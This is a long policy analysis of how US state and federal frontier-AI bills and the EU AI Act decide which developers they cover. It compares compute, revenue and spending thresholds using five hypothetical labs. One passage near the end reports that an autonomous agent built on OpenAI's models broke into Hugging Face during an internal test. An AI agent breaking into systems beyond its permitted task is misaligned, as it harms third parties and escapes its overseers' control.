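| D, two-person startup | Not covered | Not covered |
| E, university biology group | Not covered | Not covered |

The advantage of the developer trigger for A is that nobody has to decide which of its many products counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have A disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals and report big decisions in between, however it describes them.

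B is the strongest example in favor of a spending trigger, because a rule based on revenue or public release would not cover it. But B might argue that much of its $2 billion pays for running its model, for instance to trade on financial markets, and that running a model is not research. The regulator would need to see how B divides its spending between research and running the model.

D and E are far too small to be regulated, and E's model probably falls outside the definition of covered research anyway. D would not be regulated even if the law attributed all of C's compute to it, because the trigger is based on money that D has spent. Both exclusions are deliberate, since the proposal is meant to leave small developers alone and excludes narrow systems.

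C's status is uncertain because a firm with $200 million in revenue could still spend $1 billion or more on research, with investors or a government paying the difference. If C spends less than $1 billion, it falls outside both versions, even though it has a model above Anthropic's compute threshold and hacking skills that led the world a year ago. C would have exceeded the $100 million revenue threshold that Anthropic suggested in 2025.

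## Frontier AI laws in the United States

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each combine a compute trigger with a developer trigger. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and impose the heavier duties only on those that also have $500 million in annual revenue. Bills in Congress combine similar quantities in other ways, and small differences in wording determine whether a lab like B has any duties.

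### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An early draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Critics objected that the performance clause would cover more developers every year, because matching a 2024 model requires less compute each year. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the clause would have covered models trained with about 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two. The 10^26 FLOP threshold alone would also have covered more models over time, though more slowly, as chips improved and budgets grew.

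Later amendments removed the performance clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. This requirement works against the growth that critics feared. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, which is below the threshold.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the final bill's compute threshold, and the bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP. But the agency could not have waived the $100 million test for newly trained models, so the fear that the bill would eventually reach small startups was much more justified for the early draft than for the version that passed.

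In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as its stricter predecessor. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm and to be able to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do.

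SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They may not stop safety staff from reporting dangers or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

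A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. It normally has to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

The fines also depend on revenue. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a report and disclose incidents, though it faces no such fine if it fails to do so. A company whose revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion during a year stays under the lighter rules until the following January.

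### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, covered a newly trained model only if it met a threshold of 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Its duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. It therefore resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, and it would have covered B, which spends a lot but earns nothing, if B's training runs had cost enough.

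The legislature then amended the act to match California's definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revenue test is now identical to the one in SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of its duties remain stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

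New York, like California, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report. Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers, even if they access it through an API (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 combines the same two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

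New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test made the three states' laws more consistent, which helps companies that operate in all of them. But the state's heavier duties no longer apply to labs that spend a lot before they sell anything.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

SB 53 counts the compute for a model's original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. A company therefore can't keep a model below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

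Taken alone, this counting rule might make anyone who adjusts a very large open-weight model the developer of a new frontier model. SB 53 avoids this because its definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves. The startup in case D used 10^22 FLOP, so it would fall outside the law even if it had started from a model as large as A's.

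The original RAISE Act also covered distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the act applied to distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million, while SB 53 has no explicit equivalent. New York dropped this provision when it adopted California's definition of a covered model. The change may have little effect, because the original act bound only developers that had spent $100 million on frontier models and so would not have covered a startup that distilled a single model for $6 million. The provision would mainly have covered the small models that large companies sell alongside their big ones.

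### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, a frontier developer needed both a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue above $500 million made it a large frontier developer. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the large category would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. B would not have been a frontier developer, since it has no revenue.

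The sponsors later split the draft into several bills. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its safety provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's duties depend on training compute, revenue and spending, as the table shows. Its text doesn't support Saxena's (2026) report, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would set obligations according to what a system can do.

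| Category in the FRONTIER Act | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new or substantially changed model it releases; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the past 36 months | A published risk framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
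| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed private body |

A model's capabilities matter only once its developer is in one of these categories. For example, a large frontier developer has to test whether each of its frontier models could pose a catastrophic risk, but a high score on such a test can't bring a new company under the bill. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the requirements vary with the developer's size.

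The FRONTIER Act settles two accounting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute left open. It combines a developer's spending with that of its affiliates, so a developer can't lower its total by splitting research among subsidiaries. It also counts money the developer has paid or owes, however its accounts treat that money, so spreading the cost of chips over several years doesn't lower the total either.

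But the bill requires both revenue and spending, while Anthropic's draft would accept either. B might spend $6 billion in three years and still not be a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue. The $50 million revenue condition is low, at less than $17 million a year, and B could meet it through an affiliate's revenue. If B's model trades on financial markets, a regulator might also try to count the gains as revenue, a term the bill doesn't define.

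Any frontier developer that violates the reporting duties could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. This makes the bill tougher than SB 53 on companies with little revenue, at least once they release a model or have an incident.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to consider how efficient algorithms and hardware have become, but could only raise the thresholds.

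This makes sense if the main problem is that ordinary companies will one day train with 10^26 FLOP, because raising the figure would keep the law focused on the leading developers. It doesn't help if better algorithms make a 10^25 FLOP model as dangerous as today's largest ones. The official could publish that finding but would still have to ask Congress to change the law.

SB 53 instead has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to outdated definitions every year. The changes could broaden or narrow the definitions, but the legislature would have to enact them.

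The bill's emergency powers are closer to a capability trigger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. B would be subject to these orders even though it keeps its model in-house.

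The powers still apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so the Secretary could not use them against C's model however dangerous it turned out to be. An order would normally extend to modified copies of a restricted model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

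The bill is also less clear than SB 53 about fine-tuning. It counts the original training run toward a model's total compute, but doesn't require the developer to have used all of that compute itself. Suppose a startup uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. The startup could argue that only its own work counts. A regulator could reply that the startup has trained a frontier model because the total includes the original run. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's definition of a frontier developer.

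### Pre-emption and the firms below the thresholds

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, has drawn more opposition than the thresholds. It determines whether a state may regulate developers that the federal law does not cover.

The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers a narrower set of topics but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting.

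Its definition of an AI developer includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. This covers C, D and E, none of which would have federal duties. A state worried about E's biology model therefore could not require the university to report on the model's catastrophic risks, and the federal government would not require it either. States could still regulate how people use AI, enforce general laws such as consumer protection laws, and protect minors. They might be able to use these powers against D's customers after an attack, but would have little control over C's decision to publish.

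A federal law could instead set a minimum and let states go further. Trahan moved towards this after the November elections.

### What the new majorities want

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. But in the elections Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will control both chambers from January.

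On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws and displace only weaker ones. The revision would also add rules on disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. It is unclear how her test of which laws are more protective would treat a state law that covers more developers but imposes lighter duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that a week later Trahan had not released the bill's text. Lau and colleagues noted that by 1 December Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and Politico had reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

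The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill it described would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year. Those provisions were in the June draft and are not in the FRONTIER Act, so passing them would not settle whom a frontier law covers.

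Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, has said he would reject federal standards that bar states from setting stricter ones. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The act would apply only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

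Broadband Breakfast points out that Lieu's bill might not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before he introduced it. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

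A bill will also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws will remain the main American rules of this type.

### The five cases under SB 53 and Anthropic's draft

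Anthropic's draft sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, lower than SB 53's, and a company can meet the financial test through either AI revenue or research spending.

| Case | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A, large API seller | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| B, internal-only lab | Frontier developer with the lighter duties | Covered if more than half of its spending is research |
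| C, foreign open-weight firm | Not covered, because its model used too little compute | Probably not covered, because the firm is too small |
| D, two-person startup | Not covered | Not covered |
| E, university biology group | Not covered | Not covered |

B shows how much the financial test matters. Its model used twice SB 53's compute threshold, so it is a frontier developer. But a transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, which B never does. Regular reports on internal use would be the most informative for a lab like B, but California requires them only from companies with $500 million in revenue. B would have to report a critical safety incident but could not be fined for failing to do so. Under Anthropic's draft, B's research budget could subject it to the full set of duties before it had sold anything.

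C uses too little compute to be covered by SB 53, and its revenue and research budget are too small for Anthropic's draft. If California lowered its compute threshold to the one in Anthropic's draft, C would become a frontier developer, but with revenue of $200 million it would have only the lighter duties and face no fines. The same would happen if C used two and a half times as much compute for its next model. Anthropic's draft would still not cover that model unless C's revenue or research budget also grew.

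Counting inherited compute does not bring D under SB 53 either. C's training run and D's fine-tuning total 4.001×10^25 FLOP, which is still below the law's threshold, and D used only a tiny part of that compute.

E's model used a thousandth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53 and a hundredth of the threshold in Anthropic's draft. Even a much larger version might fall outside SB 53, which covers models designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A lawyer for the university could argue that a model that only designs biological molecules meets neither condition.

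## Training compute as a substitute for capability

The compute thresholds in these laws depend on three correlations described in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Researchers have found regular relationships between compute and loss, called scaling laws. The other two correlations are looser, because capabilities can appear suddenly and the harm they cause also depends on who misuses them and how well the targets are defended.

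Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it because they think the alternatives are harder for a regulator to use.

### Why lawmakers count FLOP

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. A regulator can check the figure against the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 operations, so 5,000 of them would take between ten and eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real chips run below their rated speed and would take longer. A cloud provider could confirm, without seeing the model's design or data, that someone had used the chips.

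A compute threshold also exempts most small developers, because large training runs are expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation alone would cost about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP training run and about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out the cost of staff and experiments. But a well-funded startup could afford $7 million, and the price keeps falling.

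Compute and capability are linked closely enough that Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to identify a very large model, but not to determine whether a model near a regulatory threshold is above it. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

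### A filter or a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler want to use training compute to identify which models need further scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would notify the government, test the model, and take some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer had to keep. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also uses compute as a first filter, and argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk can't replace one another.

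The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), written when Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI company. She calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and because people are bad at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale. She also points out that no model then in use met the American order's threshold of 10^26, so the order was based on a belief about future dangers rather than harms from existing systems.

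Heim and Koessler see nothing wrong with that, because models larger than any yet built are the hardest to predict. They reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them.

Both papers date from mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI announced o1. Hooker's warning about rapid change has held up better than Heim and Koessler's expectation that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually. Heim and Koessler also thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, a claim that now looks doubtful. But their account of what a threshold is for has held up. The American laws and bills described above mostly attach disclosure and testing duties to compute, and Hooker does not offer regulators another quantity that they can know before training starts.

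The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests that policymakers consider other or additional criteria, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler also recommend updating thresholds and combining them with other measures.

### Computation at the time of use

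Running a trained model, known as inference, doesn't count towards its training compute, however much it improves the answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

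Suppose someone takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 10,000 times the normal computation on each task. If each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, those four orders are worth 2.8, and the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The 0.7 is a middle value; the studies Ord draws on suggest values from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

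Many methods stop improving after a certain amount of computation. Extra inference also helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer. But developers are raising the point at which methods stop improving. Ord notes that OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The expense may not deter an attacker, who might need the extra compute for only a few important tasks.

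By Ord's rule, a user who ran C's model with 100 times the usual inference compute would get the performance of a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, twice the training compute of A's model. But A's customers could do the same with A's model and keep their lead. Extra inference compute is therefore a bigger problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger than for one meant to identify the leading models.

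Lawmakers could try to add inference compute to the total. Ord objects that whether a model was covered would then depend on how someone was using it, which would make the threshold close to a rule about use. He considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but expects it would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

### Small models with large abilities

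Developers can also improve small models during training. Epoch AI judges that o1-mini and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, yet o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 in general capability. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Kimi K2.5 used about 6×10^24 FLOP, which would put it below the European threshold, while Grok 4 used fifty times the threshold.

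Grok 4 shows that the largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. It scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 was smaller, and some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to manipulate, because a developer using a given method can't train with less of it without getting a worse model. This holds for a developer who simply trains for less time, but distillation changes the method. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the original while using less than 10^25 FLOP. The law may still cover a firm that trains both models, because of the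 original, but another developer who distills the original through its API has trained only the smaller one. Fine-tuning leaves a similar gap, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Narrow models

The American order had a second threshold, of 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether that made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers have not established good scaling laws for them. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold might suit language models with a focus on biology better, but the evidence for this is also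 thin.

A rule with only a general compute threshold would miss these biology models. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Even the order's special threshold would have missed E, because it covered only models that used more than 10^23 FLOP and E used exactly that amount.

### What to include in the total

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe pre-training, and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. Recalculating the total each time someone fine-tuned the model would also be a burden. A recital in the EU AI Act instead includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation (making training data with another model) and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training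 run.

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2×10^24 to generate synthetic data. The model is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only pre-training counts, or pre-training and reinforcement learning, but above it, at 1.1×10^25, if all three count.

These choices will matter more if developers use more of their compute in the later stages. Ord describes a method in which a developer runs a model for a long time on each problem, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process with that model. Much of the compute goes into producing examples, many of which the developer discards. A pre-training count would leave most of this out. A broader count would need rules for whether to include the compute used to produce discarded examples, and how to divide the compute used to make a data set that several models share.

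Deciding whether to count failed training runs is even harder. They add nothing to the final weights, but what the developer learns from them can make the successful run cheaper. Counting them would mean measuring something close to the developer's whole research effort, which a developer trigger does more directly.

Heim and Koessler think the exact accounting method isn't critical as long as training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a twofold difference between two counts equals only six months of growth. That reassures a regulator concerned with the whole industry more than a company just below the threshold. Toner and Fist expect strict requirements to encourage creative accounting, much as American banks' duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

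### How many models the thresholds cover

Most of the problems so far let dangerous models fall below a threshold, but a threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Inflection-2, a 2023 language model now far behind the frontier, and the video generators Sora and Veo. Both problems get worse over time if the threshold is fixed, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models below it and cheaper chips let more developers build harmless models above it.

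Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed thresholds will cover. They project the total compute the world will use for AI, estimate how much of it will go to training, and distribute that training compute over models of different sizes. The table compares their results with Epoch AI's count and with a separate forecast from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

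| Source and date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 with numerical estimates |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (median) | 24 (median) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | | About 30 (roughly 10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

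Epoch AI's latest published count includes no models released after mid-2025, so it can't show whether Kumar and Manning's figure of 77 for the end of 2026 was right. To reach that figure, developers would have had to train another 44 such models in about eighteen months, or only 22 if all the uncertain ones belong on the list. Either seems possible, given that the first 33 took a little over two years.

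The data behind all these figures are weak. Only 9 of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates, and 10 have speculative ones. In its wider database, a speculative estimate may be wrong by a factor of thirty in either direction. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, but they had also used those years to fit it, so the check is weak evidence of how well it predicts. Growth may also have slowed since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. If less compute goes into training than the forecast assumes, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

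On the other hand, a regulator might have to deal with more models than these figures include. Epoch AI can't count models that developers keep secret, such as B's, and it doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Its forecast also covers only notable models, which were fewer than half of the models it knew of above 10^23 FLOP. The exact figure for 2028 is therefore doubtful, but the number of models will clearly rise. Even if investment levels off, as in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, it forecasts 61 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

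### Fixed lines and moving lines

Kumar and Manning also examine frontier-connected thresholds, which move with the largest training run to date. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, their median forecast is that it will consistently capture 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep a regulator's work manageable, but the threshold would also rise past models it once covered.

Grok 4 is the largest known training run, which would put the threshold at 5×10^25 FLOP today. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the threshold would rise to 2.5×10^26 FLOP in a year.

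| Case | Fixed at 10^25 | Fixed at 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run, now | A tenth of the largest run, in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large API seller | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B, internal-only lab | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| C, foreign open-weight firm | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D, two-person startup | Only if C's compute counts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
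| E, university biology group | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

B's model would leave the regime within a year without becoming any safer. A's would leave a year later, when the threshold reached 1.25×10^27. That suits a law meant to gather information about new capabilities, but the models no longer covered might still be able to help someone attack a hospital network.

If a law kept a model covered permanently once it had crossed the line, B would still have duties for its old model, while a competitor that trained an equally capable one a year later would have none. The number of covered models would also grow every year, which the moving line was supposed to prevent.

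To set a moving threshold, a regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run. Developers often keep this secret, so the regulator would need confidential reports from the leading firms. It would then have to announce the threshold, which would reveal roughly how much compute the leader had used.

Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma over whether to lower or raise a compute threshold over time. To keep the threshold at a constant level of capability, a regulator has to lower it as algorithms improve, which brings in more and smaller developers. Limiting the burden on those developers means raising the threshold and accepting more risk. A threshold tied to constant capability would work like the performance clause in SB 1047's early draft. It would fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 in two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 and followed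 the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would reach 2.5×10^27 in the same period, 2,500 times higher than the first.

One proposed remedy is to count effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP by a method four times as efficient as an older one would count as 4×10^25. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Measuring a method's efficiency requires training the model and testing its performance, so the developer no longer knows the figure before training begins. Researchers also haven't agreed on which performance measure to use. And a regulator that can test the finished model could test it directly for dangerous capabilities.

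## The European Union's systemic-risk designation

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", and it uses training compute to determine who has the burden of proof. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has these capabilities, and the developer must persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that it doesn't. If a model was trained with less, the Commission can still impose the same duties, but it has to make the case itself.

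Article 51 of the EU's AI Act defines systemic-risk models, and Article 52 sets out how a model enters or leaves that class. Articles 53 and 54 apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even from outside the EU. Unlike the American laws, the Act has no revenue or spending test.

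### A capability test with a compute presumption

A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with the best existing ones rather than referring to a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon. The European Commission therefore expects the required level to rise over time, as it explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

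The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which let it amend technical parts of a law without passing a new one. Until it does, developers must notify the Commission of a newly trained model only if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, even though a model below that threshold may still meet the legal test.

Under Article 52 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission wants developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, so a notice can be due before the model exists. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly estimates 9×10^24 FLOP need not notify, even if the true figure is as high as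 1.17×10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also settle some questions about which computation counts. A developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge. If it distilled the new model from a larger one, it can also leave out the larger model's training, although this may help less if the larger model is its own. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, which could bring firm A's smaller versions under the rules along with the original.

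### Contesting the presumption

A provider can contest the presumption in its notice. It has to show that the presumption is clearly doubtful for its model, using evidence such as benchmark results, performance forecasts or design details. Safeguards don't count, because in the European Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The added duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments and end only if it accepts them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

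C's model, at 4×10^25 FLOP, is above the compute threshold, so C must notify the Commission if it offers the weights in the EU. But C could argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, because its hacking skills are a year out of date and its compute is only 8% of A's. The Commission might reject this argument, because it also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and C's is at four times the threshold. If the Commission agreed, C would escape the added duties even though its model can do everything that made last year's leading models worrying. A compute threshold that moves with the frontier has the same drawback.

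### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, which are roughly the weights
- the quality or size of the training data
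- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, time or energy used
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

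The first three criteria describe what went into building the model. The benchmark criterion comes closest to a capability trigger, and the European Commission's help desk for the Act advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The last two are impact thresholds, so the Commission could designate a modestly capable model because many businesses depend on it.

Designation could also cover an efficient model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the presumption misses if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is right. But the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then an open-weight model may have spread widely. By contrast, a provider that was above 10^25 FLOP and failed to notify has duties from the moment it met the condition, and the Commission can fine it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six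 months, but must offer new reasons.

### The added duties and the open-source exemption

Developers of ordinary general-purpose models mostly have to document them. Systemic-risk status adds duties to look for dangers and reduce them.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
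| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| An authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
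| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Providers must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, and the European Commission counts that period from the main pre-training run.

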